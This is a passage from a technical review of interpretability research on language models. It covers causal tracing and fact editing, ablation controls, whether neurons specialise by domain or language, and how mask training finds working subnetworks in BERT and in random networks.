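A second network estimates how much the model needs each piece at each token, as a number $g$ between 0 and 1. The training program then multiplies each piece by a number between $g$ and 1, and penalises any change in the model's output. A piece with $g = 1$ must stay fully on, while one with $g = 0$ can be anywhere from off to fully on. The program picks some multipliers at random and searches for others that change the output as much as possible. Another penalty keeps the values of $g$ low, so that the second network rates few pieces as necessary at each token.

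The search for damaging multipliers finds important components that ordinary ablation can miss. Suppose one component adds 5 to some quantity and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so they look unnecessary, but removing either one alone shifts the quantity by 5. With this search, the method has to count both as important.

The decomposition uses general text and no task labels, but it requires a separate training run for each model. Braun and colleagues applied it to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, less than 1% of the size of Llama 3.1 8B. They found pieces that spanned several attention heads, and edited some by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons. They say they are "not confident" that their choice of training penalties is optimal. Adapting a model this way would still require finding which pieces a given task uses, perhaps with one of the other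 methods.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that researchers can know where a model stores a fact without knowing where to change it. They located facts by causal tracing, which adds random noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence and then restores the original vectors in a few layers. In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of", but only 0.001 once noise was added. The layers that bring back most of the lost probability when restored seem to carry the fact.

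The researchers then replaced 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using an editing method called ROME that changes one feed-forward weight matrix in a chosen layer. At layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

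ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time on average in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But other editing methods gave similar results. The researchers also designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible. On that task, tracing was related to success, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer. A likely reason is that tracing shows where information passes during normal operation, while an edit only has to add a strong enough signal somewhere that later layers will pick it up, which could be done in many places.

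Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed that a successful edit can be misleading evidence of where a capability is located. They tested 16 attention heads that an earlier study had linked to truthful answers. That study's steering method worked much better on these heads than on random ones. But when they used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets did just as well. Of 24 heads picked at random and edited one at a time, five each made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning had.

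Results since then have been mixed. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing located the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is in layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the sentence was worded. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) finds that edits worked better in places where tracing effects were stronger. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines two models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other.

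So whether knowing the location helps with editing seems to depend on the model, and researchers have to check it each time. The same is true of adaptation, where removing a head may ruin a model's arithmetic but amplifying that head won't necessarily improve the arithmetic. Researchers looking for components to amplify should test them by amplifying them and measuring the result.

### Controls for a sound test

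Removing five selected heads may lower a model's score on a task even if those heads have no special role in it, because removing any five might have the same effect. The basic check is to remove many random sets of the same size, preferably from the same layers, since some layers matter more than others. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) compared its chosen heads with ten such sets, none of which contained a chosen head. Reversing the output of 32 heads linked to toxic language roughly halved the number of toxic responses on one test, while reversing the random sets reduced it by only about 5%.

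Without this control, a plausible selection can look better than it is. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) studied a transformer trained on gene activity in cells and ranked its heads by how well their attention matched known links between genes. Removing 20 random heads did more damage than removing the top-ranked ones.

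Testing on held-out data guards against selecting components by luck. Suppose that removing any head changes ten answers on the discovery set, and that each change is equally likely to make a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. The chance that all ten answers become wrong is 1 in 1,024. In a model with 1,024 heads, one head on average would therefore appear to contribute ten correct answers purely by chance. This apparent effect would disappear on new examples.

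Huang combined both checks on the copying task, in which GPT-2 small sees four words, then the first three again, and should continue with the fourth. Huang chose five heads on 100 examples and tested them on another 100. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for random heads from the same layers, and none of 1,000 random draws of either kind matched the selected five.

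The remaining check is to measure unrelated tasks, since some heads matter for nearly everything. Bair and colleagues found a head in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B whose removal lowered mathematics scores by 81 points and general benchmark scores by 38, so measuring only mathematics would have made it look specific to mathematics. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* uses a strict measure of specificity, which is the damage to the target task minus the largest damage to any other task. By this measure, the English neurons that Le and Li found with CRANE score only about 2 points, because removing them lowered scores by 11 points in English and 9 in Vietnamese.

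The model must also be able to do the unrelated tasks, or removing components cannot lower its accuracy on them. GPT-2 small, for example, got none of Huang's arithmetic questions right. Log-probabilities can still change in such cases, and Huang used them to compare the two tasks. The five heads mattered somewhat more for copying than for arithmetic, but about 8% of random sets showed at least as large a difference. When Huang repeated the test with 500 examples, the heads still affected copying, but 27% of random sets showed at least as large a difference between the tasks, so the evidence that the effect was specific to copying did not hold up.

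## Do ordinary language models have separable parts?

To test whether a model's coding ability is separate from its other abilities, one can remove the neurons that favour code and see whether the model still handles ordinary text. In 2023, a researcher tried this with OPT and Galactica, two families of Meta models, using sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The researcher compared how often each feed-forward neuron was active on code and on the Pile, a large collection of general text, then removed neurons in steps, starting with those that most favoured code. Plotting accuracy on code against accuracy on the Pile after each step gives a curve, from which a separability score is calculated. The score is 0% if the two accuracies fall together in a straight line, and 100% if accuracy on code reaches zero before accuracy on the Pile starts to fall.

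The larger models scored about 65% to 75%, and the smaller ones 45% to 65%. Python was much harder to separate from code in general, with scores of 20% to 35% in the larger models and 0% to 20% in the smaller ones. Removing feed-forward neurons separated the abilities better than removing parts of attention heads.

These scores are rough because they measure next-token prediction, where a small change can accompany a large change in what a model can do. The Pile is also about 10% code, so a model that had lost only its coding ability would still have done worse on it. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) describes experiments with the same pairs of datasets, but with most of the code filtered out of the Pile. The 2023 researcher also noticed that accuracy sometimes rose again after several rounds of removal, perhaps because backup components had taken over.

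### Forty-six tasks in four domains

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, by Han, Andreas, Fedorenko and de Varda, covers many more tasks and much larger models. The researchers took four domains from neuroscience that studies link to different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They wrote or collected 46 tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are", adding numbers, predicting whether an object will float, and inferring how someone feels after losing a competition. They used attribution patching on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters to find the 0.1% of feed-forward neurons most important for each task.

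To compare two tasks, they divided the number of neurons their sets shared by the number in at least one of the sets. The average was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. In a model with two million neurons, each set has 2,000, so two tasks from the same domain would share about 457 neurons and two from different domains about 117. Two random sets of that size would share only about two, so the sets for different domains, though mostly distinct, overlap much more than chance would produce.

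The researchers also tested whether the neurons matter. They ran the model on one task and replaced the activations of another task's neurons with the values those neurons would have on an altered version of the problem. For "86 + 15 =", for example, the neurons would get their values from "86 + 16 =". The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Domain of the chosen neurons | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on same domain | Loss on other domains |
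|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All | 46 | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

All six models show the same pattern, but it is much stronger in some domains than in others. The result for social reasoning narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.074). The overall loss of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain comparisons. If each domain counted equally, the average loss would be about 19 points. Many of the formal tasks are close variants of each other, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words, so it would be surprising if they used different neurons.

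### Misleading a neuron or switching it off

The replacement values in this test do more than remove information. In the example above, they push the model towards 102 when the right answer is 101. Adapting a model by switching the neurons off would set them to zero instead.

Han and colleagues tried this in Qwen2.5-32B, and the losses were much smaller. Zeroing the neurons for a formal task lowered scores on other formal tasks by 6.2 points instead of 32.9. The drop was 8.5 points instead of 19.6 for language, 3.7 instead of 14.9 for physical reasoning, and 1.5 instead of 5.6 for social reasoning. Scores on tasks in other domains fell by at most 0.7 points. The effects were still specific, but the model kept most of each capability, so zeroing these small sets of neurons would not be enough to remove one.

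Choosing more neurons does more damage, but the damage is less specific to the domain. In the same model, again with misleading values, choosing the top 0.05% of neurons made tasks in the same domain lose 15.0 points and tasks in other domains lose 1.2. With the top 5%, the losses were 43.0 and 16.6 points. The overlap between sets also became less domain-specific as the sets grew. Across the six models, same-domain overlap was 5.4 times cross-domain overlap for the smallest sets, but only 1.4 times for the largest.

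In one example, the researchers asked the larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they zeroed the top 5% of neurons for language, the physics in its answer stayed correct but the grammar deteriorated. Zeroing the top 5% for physical reasoning instead made the physics wrong and left the grammar fine. This is a double dissociation, although only in a single example.

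### Shared reasoning or shared wording?

Tasks in one domain also resemble each other on the surface. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings. The overlap might therefore come from neurons that respond to the topic and contribute little to the reasoning.

One check repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do most of the language tasks but almost none of the others. It answered both versions of a problem correctly 77% of the time in language, 3% in formal reasoning, 5% in physical reasoning and 9% in social reasoning. Guessing would give 25%, and GPT-2 fell below that in the three reasoning domains because it tended to give the same answer to both versions. Same-domain overlap was 2.7 times cross-domain overlap in GPT-2, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the larger models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6. So the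 prompts alone do not produce the full pattern. However, attribution patching measures differences between the two versions, so it has little to measure in a model that barely registers them.

The researchers also tried to recover the four domains from the text of the prompts. They grouped the tasks automatically and scored each grouping from 0 (chance) to 1 (a perfect match with the domains). Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, compared with 0.39 for a separate model that represents the meaning of whole sentences and 0.12 for word counts. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after the researchers accounted for similarity in meaning. The effect was 0.14 standard deviations when they measured similarity with the sentence model, and 0.38 to 0.47 with the other three measures. Similarity in meaning therefore seems to explain only part of the overlap.

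The format of a task may also affect which neurons are chosen. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a new one. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured the effect of format by choosing neurons separately for multiple-choice questions and for tasks that require a written answer. Sets for the same kind of content in different formats shared 35% of their neurons on average. Sets chosen from different samples with the same kind of content and the same format shared 61% to 67%. A set of "physics neurons" chosen from a single template could therefore include many neurons that handle the template.

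### Languages separate better than school subjects

Armstrong and colleagues found a sharp difference between two kinds of domain. The first kind was four groups of school subjects (quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science), and the second was English, Spanish, Chinese and code. For each kind, they chose neurons by how strongly each favoured one domain, working with the 939,008 feed-forward neurons in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B combined.

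On the school subjects, no neuron reached a share of 0.60, the threshold for a strong preference, and 99% were below 0.39. The models still represented the subject of a question, because a linear classifier could identify it from the activations more than 85% of the time. A model can carry information about a subject in the joint pattern of many neurons without having neurons specialized for it.

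On languages and code, 0.65% to 1.14% of neurons had a share above 0.60. The researchers then zeroed the 2% of neurons that most favoured each domain and measured how much the model's loss at predicting text rose, beyond the rise from zeroing the same number of random neurons. In the domain the neurons favoured, this extra loss averaged 1.82 nats in the Qwen model, 2.19 in Llama and 3.37 in Mistral, which divides the typical probability of the correct next token by about 6, 9 and 29 respectively. In the other domains, the extra loss averaged close to zero.

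The most extreme case was Chinese in Mistral. Removing the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese text by 8.58 nats, which divides the probability by about 5,300, but raised the loss on English by only 0.013 nats. Removing just 0.5% of the model's neurons (2,293) still raised the loss on Chinese by 6.09 nats. English was the least concentrated of the four domains in every model.

The sets of neurons for different languages overlapped by at most 0.3%. This is weaker evidence of separate parts than it sounds, because the sets for school subjects also overlapped very little, by at most 1.6%. The selection method makes low overlap likely, since a neuron's shares add up to one and an unusually high share for one domain leaves less for the others. The damage measurements do distinguish languages from subjects.

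Removing the neurons chosen for a subject lowered accuracy on that subject by an average of 0.12 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and on the other subjects by 0.03 to 0.08. The ratio between the two drops never exceeded 2.4, whereas for languages it ranged from 37 to 595. Armstrong and colleagues describe the subject results as flat, which is fair compared with the languages, but a ratio of 2.4 is still consistent with some specialisation. It is similar to some of the ratios that Han and colleagues present as evidence of modularity. In their study, removing neurons from the social domain damaged social tasks 2.1 times as much as removing neurons from other domains, though the difference was not statistically significant. Neither group set a threshold in advance for calling a model modular.

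### Code neurons and school mathematics

Code and mathematics were hard to separate. When Armstrong and colleagues removed the neurons for code, the models also became much worse at GSM8K, even though its school mathematics problems are written in ordinary English. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
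| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Removing the code neurons lowered the score by 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons did. The test used only 150 problems, so each percentage has a standard error of up to about four points, and Qwen's apparent improvement after random removal is probably noise. The effect of the code neurons is too large and consistent to be noise. In Llama, removing the English or Chinese neurons also lowered the score, by 13.3 and 10.0 points respectively, so mathematics does not depend on the code neurons alone.

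Han and colleagues found that mathematics and code also share many neurons in larger models, which fits their decision to put both under formal reasoning. This overlap is a problem for someone who wants to remove one and keep the other, because switching off a mathematics tutor's coding neurons might also make it much worse at mathematics.

Armstrong and colleagues propose that models develop separate neurons where different parts of the training data already used different tokens. Chinese and English text share few tokens, so training on Chinese mostly adjusts neurons that English does not rely on. Biology and physics questions share much of their vocabulary and grammar, so training on either adjusts many of the same neurons.

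This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by training models on different data. Removing Chinese neurons hurt mathematics most in Llama, and they attribute this to how much Chinese mathematics each model had "presumably" seen. They had no figures for that, and the effect was small in Qwen, a model from a Chinese company. Tokens alone also don't easily explain the results on physical and social reasoning, since both kinds of task are in plain English but rely on partly different neurons.

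### How both results can hold

The apparent disagreement between the two studies may come from their different domains. One finds separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning, and the other finds none for different subjects. Questions about history and biology may both require a model to recall a fact and choose an answer. Predicting whether a brick will float and working out why a colleague is angry may require different computations.

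They also chose neurons differently. Suppose a neuron's average activation is 2 on each of four domains. Its share for each domain is 0.25, so activation selectivity would not select it. But on physical problems, its activation might be 3 when the object floats and 1 when it sinks. If later layers use that difference to choose the answer, attribution patching would select the neuron. Activation selectivity could also select a neuron that attribution patching would not, such as one that is active on all Chinese text but has the same activation on both versions of a problem.

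Results on languages suggest that the degree of separation found depends on how neurons are selected. Le and Li used CRANE, which selects neurons by their contribution to the output, and found much less separation between languages than Armstrong and colleagues did. Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered scores by 14.9 points in Vietnamese, 10.6 in English and 6.5 in Chinese. Le and Li call such neurons selective but not exclusive. The scores come from multiple-choice tests, so some of the neurons may have helped with answering such questions in any language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) treats neurons that serve several languages as a separate category from those that serve only one.

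The studies also differ in model size. The models in one have at most 7 billion parameters, and those in the other have at least 24 billion. Abilities might be more separable in larger models, but there is no clear trend among the larger models tested. Same-domain overlap was 4.8 times cross-domain overlap in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 4.1 times in the 72-billion-parameter one. Neither research team tried the other's selection method on its own tasks, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from domains, method or size.

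### Neurons inside mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model already has divisions, but in the usual design nobody assigns its experts to subjects. Zhou and colleagues looked for specialised neurons inside and across the experts of six such models. They scored neuron $i$ in expert $e$ by the size of its contribution to the layer's output:

$$I_i^e = \left(\sum_t \left[p^e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\right]^2\right)^{1/2} \lVert w_i^e\rVert_2$$

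Here $p^e(t)$ is the weight the router gives the expert at token $t$, $a_i^e(t)$ is the neuron's activation, and $w_i^e$ is its value vector. If the router weight is 0.3, the activation is 2 and the value vector has length 5, the neuron adds a vector of length 3 at that token. The formula combines these lengths over all the tokens in a domain's texts.

The researchers selected the top 6.25% of neurons for each of five domains (chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code). Sets selected using two samples of text from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their neurons, and sets from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Random sets would share about 6%. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Han and colleagues, because "same domain" here means more text of the same kind, not a different task.

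They then removed the top 10% of neurons for each domain. Without the code neurons, all six models failed nearly every programming problem, including models that had solved over 95% of one set. Without the mathematics neurons, accuracy on GSM8K fell to about 1% or less. Removing a random 10% of neurons never lowered the score on any task by more than 16 points. The selected neurons are therefore necessary for tasks in their domain. But the researchers tested each ablated model only on tasks from the matching domain, so these results do not show that the neurons are specific to that domain. A model without its mathematics neurons might also have been unable to write code or hold a conversation.

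When Qwen1.5's medical neurons were removed, its accuracy on a set of medical questions with the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe" rose from 14.6% to as much as 46.4%. The increase came from a change in the model's preferred answer. The original model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, and without those neurons it mostly answered "yes" or "no". Always answering "yes" would have scored 55.2%. The researchers left Qwen1.5's result on these questions out of their comparison.

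Specialisation also appeared early in training. Zhou and colleagues examined OLMoE, an open model with many saved training checkpoints. At the earliest point they examined, after 20 billion tokens, samples from the same domain already shared 50 percentage points more of their neurons than samples from different domains. The gap hardly changed after that, but the neurons in each set did. The ranking of neurons at the start of pretraining had a correlation of only 0.34 with the ranking at the end. Rankings changed much less during instruction tuning and the other stages after pretraining. A selection made on a pretrained model may therefore still be useful for its instruction-tuned version, but probably not for another model trained from scratch.

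### Can one task's components do another task?

The studies so far mostly remove neurons and look for damage. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, also tested whether a small part of a model can produce the right answer, comparing formal tasks with functional ones. The five formal tasks, which concern the form of language, included subject-verb agreement and forming the plural of an invented word. The functional tasks, which require knowledge or reasoning, included naming a country's capital and tracking which object is in which box.

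They looked for a circuit for each task, which is a set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks. To test a circuit, they let its connections carry values from the original input and made all the others carry values from an altered input. The score is

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

where $m$ is the whole model's preference for the right answer, $m_\emptyset$ is its preference when every connection carries altered values, and $m_C$ is the result with the circuit. Suppose the model prefers "are" to "is" by 0.8 on the original sentence and by −0.8 on the altered one. A circuit that restores the preference to 0.56 scores (0.56 + 0.8) / 1.6 = 0.85. The researchers added connections until each circuit reached that score. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the circuits contained between 0.7% and 3% of all connections on average, depending on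 the task.

The circuits overlapped little, but they did not form a separate language region. The median overlap was 15% between circuits for two formal tasks, 11% for two functional tasks, and 11% for a formal and a functional task. The circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, which are nearly the same task, overlapped by 43%. Every circuit included every feed-forward block, and most of the connections that all the circuits shared ran between those blocks.

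The division between formal and functional tasks was clearer when the researchers ran one task's circuit on another task. The median score was 0.11 when both tasks were formal and 0.14 when both were functional, but only 0.01 to 0.05 when one was formal and the other functional. The division was more pronounced when they built the circuits from whole components or individual neurons. Even so, a typical circuit for one formal task recovered only about a tenth of the model's performance on another, far too little to serve as a language module that someone could extract once and use for every grammatical task.

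Han and colleagues found that language was the most separate domain in their larger models. The contrast between the two studies may come partly from how much each group tried to capture. Hanna and colleagues kept adding connections until they had recovered 85% of the task, which brings in general components that many tasks need. Han and colleagues took only the most important 0.1% of neurons, and their results became less specific as they took more. If this is the reason, the parts that look most separate are only the most specialised parts of a capability, and a set complete enough to do the task would overlap much more with the sets for other tasks.

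A circuit's score also shows only limited sufficiency. The rest of the model still runs on a sentence that differs from the original by a word or so, and it supplies most of the grammar and context. The circuit only has to carry the detail that changes the answer, so a circuit with 1% of the connections is not a working model at 1% of the size. The experiments of Han, Armstrong, Zhou and their colleagues show that some neurons are necessary for a capability and, where the researchers measured other tasks, how specific those neurons are. None of these groups tested whether one domain's neurons could perform its tasks with the rest of the model switched off.

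## Can a small part of a model do a task alone?

Keeping one part of a model and discarding the rest works only if that part can do the task alone. Researchers have tested this mainly by training masks on BERT and closely related models, and most of the key experiments date from 2020 to 2022. These models are small by current standards (the base version of BERT has about 110 million parameters). People mostly use them to label text, such as marking film reviews as positive or negative, rather than to write it.

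### How mask training works

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, give each weight $w$ a score $s$, which starts at a random value. The weight stays active if its score reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \hat{w} = w\,m$$

The training program runs labelled examples through the network, using the masked weights $\hat{w}$, and measures the error $\mathcal{L}$. It then has to adjust the scores, but the threshold gets in the way. A tiny change in a score almost never carries it across the threshold, so the error stays the same and the gradient is zero. The usual solution, the straight-through estimator, ignores the threshold when computing the gradient and treats the score as if it were the mask value:

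$$s \leftarrow s - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m} = s - \eta\,w\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat{w}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. In an invented example, a weight of 0.5 has a score of 0.03, and the threshold is 0.01. The gradient for the masked weight is 0.2, so a smaller weight would reduce the error. With $\eta = 0.3$, the score drops by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03, to zero, which is below the threshold, so the mask removes the weight.

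A removed weight can also come back, because the update still uses its stored value to change its score. Gao and colleagues, whose method replaces the hard threshold with an S-shaped curve, examined a mask that removed 99% of BERT's weights and found that 12.3% of the surviving weights had been removed earlier in training and then returned. When they made every removal permanent, performance fell on all three of their tasks.

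So far, nothing pushes the program to remove a weight that does no harm. To get a small subnetwork, researchers add a penalty on size:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i$$

Here $d$ is the number of weights, and $p_i$ is the probability that weight $i$ stays active, since the mask in this version is partly random during training. If $\lambda$ is 1, removing another 10% of the weights lowers the penalty by 0.1, which is worthwhile if the task error rises by less than 0.1. At the end, a threshold turns the mask into zeros and ones. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) still uses this procedure. Gao and colleagues get a similar effect by subtracting a small constant from every score at each step, so a weight survives only if training on the task keeps raising its score.

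### The results on BERT

Zhao and colleagues used no size penalty. They compared masking with fine-tuning on eleven tasks, including sentiment, grammar and finding names in a text. For BERT, the average score was 86.3 with either method. For DistilBERT, a smaller version, masking scored 83.7 and fine-tuning 83.9. For RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but was trained differently, masking scored 87.2 and fine-tuning 88.7. Most of that gap came from one task with only 2,500 training examples, where masking scored nine points lower.

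Zhao and colleagues got these results without changing any weights. BERT needs a new output layer for each task, and they gave this layer random weights and masked it like the other layers. But they kept a large part of the model. Their masks started with 5% of the weights removed, and the finished masks still removed too few to make the model faster. In a separate test on four tasks, masks that started with 95% of the weights removed performed badly.

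Gao and colleagues removed many more weights, but they trained the output network in the ordinary way. They report that with up to half its weights removed, masked BERT performed about as well as fine-tuned BERT, with no statistically significant difference on two of the three tasks. This may overstate the result, since figures elsewhere in their study imply an accuracy on sentiment of 90.8% with a fifth of the weights removed and 85.6% with half removed, while Zhao and colleagues got 93.3% on the same task by fine-tuning.

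Gao and colleagues also tested whether it matters which weights remain. They shuffled each finished mask within its layers, so that every layer kept the same number of weights but in random places, and retrained the output network. The table gives accuracy on sentiment and on natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing scores about 50% on sentiment and about 33% on inference. The scores for the learned masks follow from the losses the researchers report for the version that removes weights permanently.

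| Weights removed | Sentiment, learned mask | Sentiment, shuffled mask | Inference, learned mask | Inference, shuffled mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.6 | 80.8 | 70.9 | 60.1 |
| 90% | 83.6 | 72.0 | 67.9 | 40.3 |
| 99% | 81.0 | 50.9 | 62.8 | 35.3 |

With half the weights removed, choosing which weights to keep adds only five points of accuracy on sentiment. The rest of the accuracy comes from the trained output network and from what almost any half of BERT retains. With 99% removed, all of the accuracy above chance comes from the choice of weights. That accuracy is well below what fine-tuning achieves, but the result is better evidence that a small part of the model can do something useful.

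In another check, they multiplied each weight by a random factor, usually within 1% of one, and sentiment accuracy fell to 49.1% at every level of removal. They take this as a sign that the method picks the most important weights, but something may have been wrong with the test. A model would score exactly 49.1% by always giving the less common of the two answers. They also saw similar results when the changes were ten times smaller, even though storing weights in a common 16-bit format can change them by up to 0.4%, usually with little harm.

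In *A Win-win Deal*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022) tested BERT on inference, paraphrase detection and fact checking. Using masks to remove up to half the weights in its transformer layers worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. They also masked the output layer, but not the other parameters outside the transformer layers. There are about 26 million of these, and most represent individual words, so at least 68 million of the model's 110 million parameters remained.

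They also tested whether the masked models relied on shortcuts. Fine-tuned BERT tends to label two sentences as having the same meaning when they share many words, which is often correct in the training data. With a training objective that gives less weight to examples a simple shortcut can solve, masking and fine-tuning again performed about equally, including on test sets where the shortcut fails. Masks generally worked better on a BERT that had already been fine-tuned, but then masking no longer reduces the amount of training. Grafting, which copies a small set of fine-tuned weights into the pretrained model, doesn't reduce it either, because it also requires fine-tuning first.

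### Masks also work on random networks

Masks can produce working subnetworks even in untrained networks, so finding a mask that works for each task doesn't by itself show that pretrained BERT already contained a subnetwork for that task.

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* that masking is itself a form of training. They trained masks on small image classifiers while leaving the weights at their random starting values. On handwritten digits, the masked network reached 95.3% accuracy, compared with 97.7% for the same network with trained weights. On small photographs in ten categories, one network reached 65.4%, compared with 75.4%. When they scaled up the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones, their deepest network came within two points of ordinary training.

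Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, did this on a much larger scale. Their method, edge-popup, keeps the highest-scoring weights in each layer, with the percentage fixed in advance. Inside a large random network, it found a subnetwork that matched a smaller trained network on ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing a thousand kinds of object in photographs. They did not train any weights, even in the output layer.

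They explain this by the number of possible subnetworks. If a given subnetwork has a tiny probability $q$ of being good enough, and there are $S$ subnetworks, the probability that none of them is good enough is roughly

$$(1-q)^S$$

A layer with 40 weights has $2^{40}$ possible masks, or about a trillion. Even if only one in a billion were good enough, we would expect about 1,100 good ones, and the chance of having none would be almost zero. That chance is calculated as if subnetworks were independent, although they share weights. Still, mathematicians have since proved that large enough random networks contain good subnetworks.

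Finding such subnetworks remains difficult, according to *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026). One obstacle is that users of the search method edge-popup must choose in advance how many weights to keep in each layer. For a toy network with 950 weights in three layers, there are over 18 million combinations of these numbers. *Double-Scoring* adds a dummy for every weight, with its own score but no effect on the network, and keeps the top-scoring half of the combined list. The more dummies are kept, the fewer real weights remain, so training determines how many weights each layer keeps. On pictures of clothing in ten categories, a variant that keeps a smaller share of the list removed 81% of a random network's weights and reached 82.7% accuracy. Removing weights at random gave about 9% to 12%, no better than guessing.

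A random network contains no information about clothing, so all of that accuracy comes from training the mask. The same could be true of a BERT mask with an entry for every weight.

When Zhao and colleagues started from different random scores, they got different masks that performed equally well. Masks for similar tasks also tended to differ. The masks would probably agree more if BERT had a single subsystem for sentiment, although a model with many duplicate parts could also produce differing masks. The researchers also mixed the weights of a masked model and a fine-tuned one in varying proportions, and accuracy stayed high throughout. Masking and fine-tuning therefore seem to reach closely related solutions. This is encouraging for masking as a substitute for fine-tuning, but it does not suggest that masking finds something already in the model that fine-tuning has to build.

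### Comparing pretrained and reset models

One way to tell whether training a mask finds an existing ability or creates a new one is to train one mask on a pretrained model and another on a copy with random weights, then compare the results. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) did this with BERT in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*. They wanted to know what BERT had learned in pretraining, so their method, subnetwork probing, had to be able to find an ability but not easily create one.

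Their masks were coarser than the ones above, with one entry for each neuron instead of each weight. They used the size penalty and trained a separate output layer for each task. The tasks were labelling parts of speech, identifying grammatical relations in a sentence, and finding names. They reset BERT in two ways, either randomizing the transformer layers' weights while keeping the pretrained word vectors, or randomizing both.

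| Task and method | Pretrained | Layers reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parts of speech, fine-tuning | 95.7 | 86.5 | 84.4 |
| Grammatical relations, mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Grammatical relations, fine-tuning | 89.9 | 79.1 | 74.5 |
| Names, mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Names, fine-tuning | 93.7 | 81.8 | 70.1 |

On grammatical relations, resetting the layers lowered the mask's score by 32.6 points but fine-tuning's by only 10.8. Fine-tuning can learn much of this task from scratch, while a neuron mask depends heavily on what the layers learned in pretraining. So the mask's success on the pretrained model is good evidence that the layers already held most of what the task needs. The evidence is much weaker for parts of speech, where resetting the layers lowered the mask's score by only six points. This small drop is expected,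 because you can often tell a noun from a verb without the rest of the sentence, and the word vectors alone carry that information.

Cao and colleagues then reduced the mask to a single entry for each weight matrix, or 72 bits in total, and the probe still did well on parts of speech and grammatical relations. So few bits can store very little information about grammar. The trained output layer can store more, but it was also trained in the reset models, where the probe did much worse. In the pretrained model, the surviving weights were concentrated in lower layers for parts of speech, higher ones for grammatical relations and higher still for names, while in the model with reset layers they were spread evenly.

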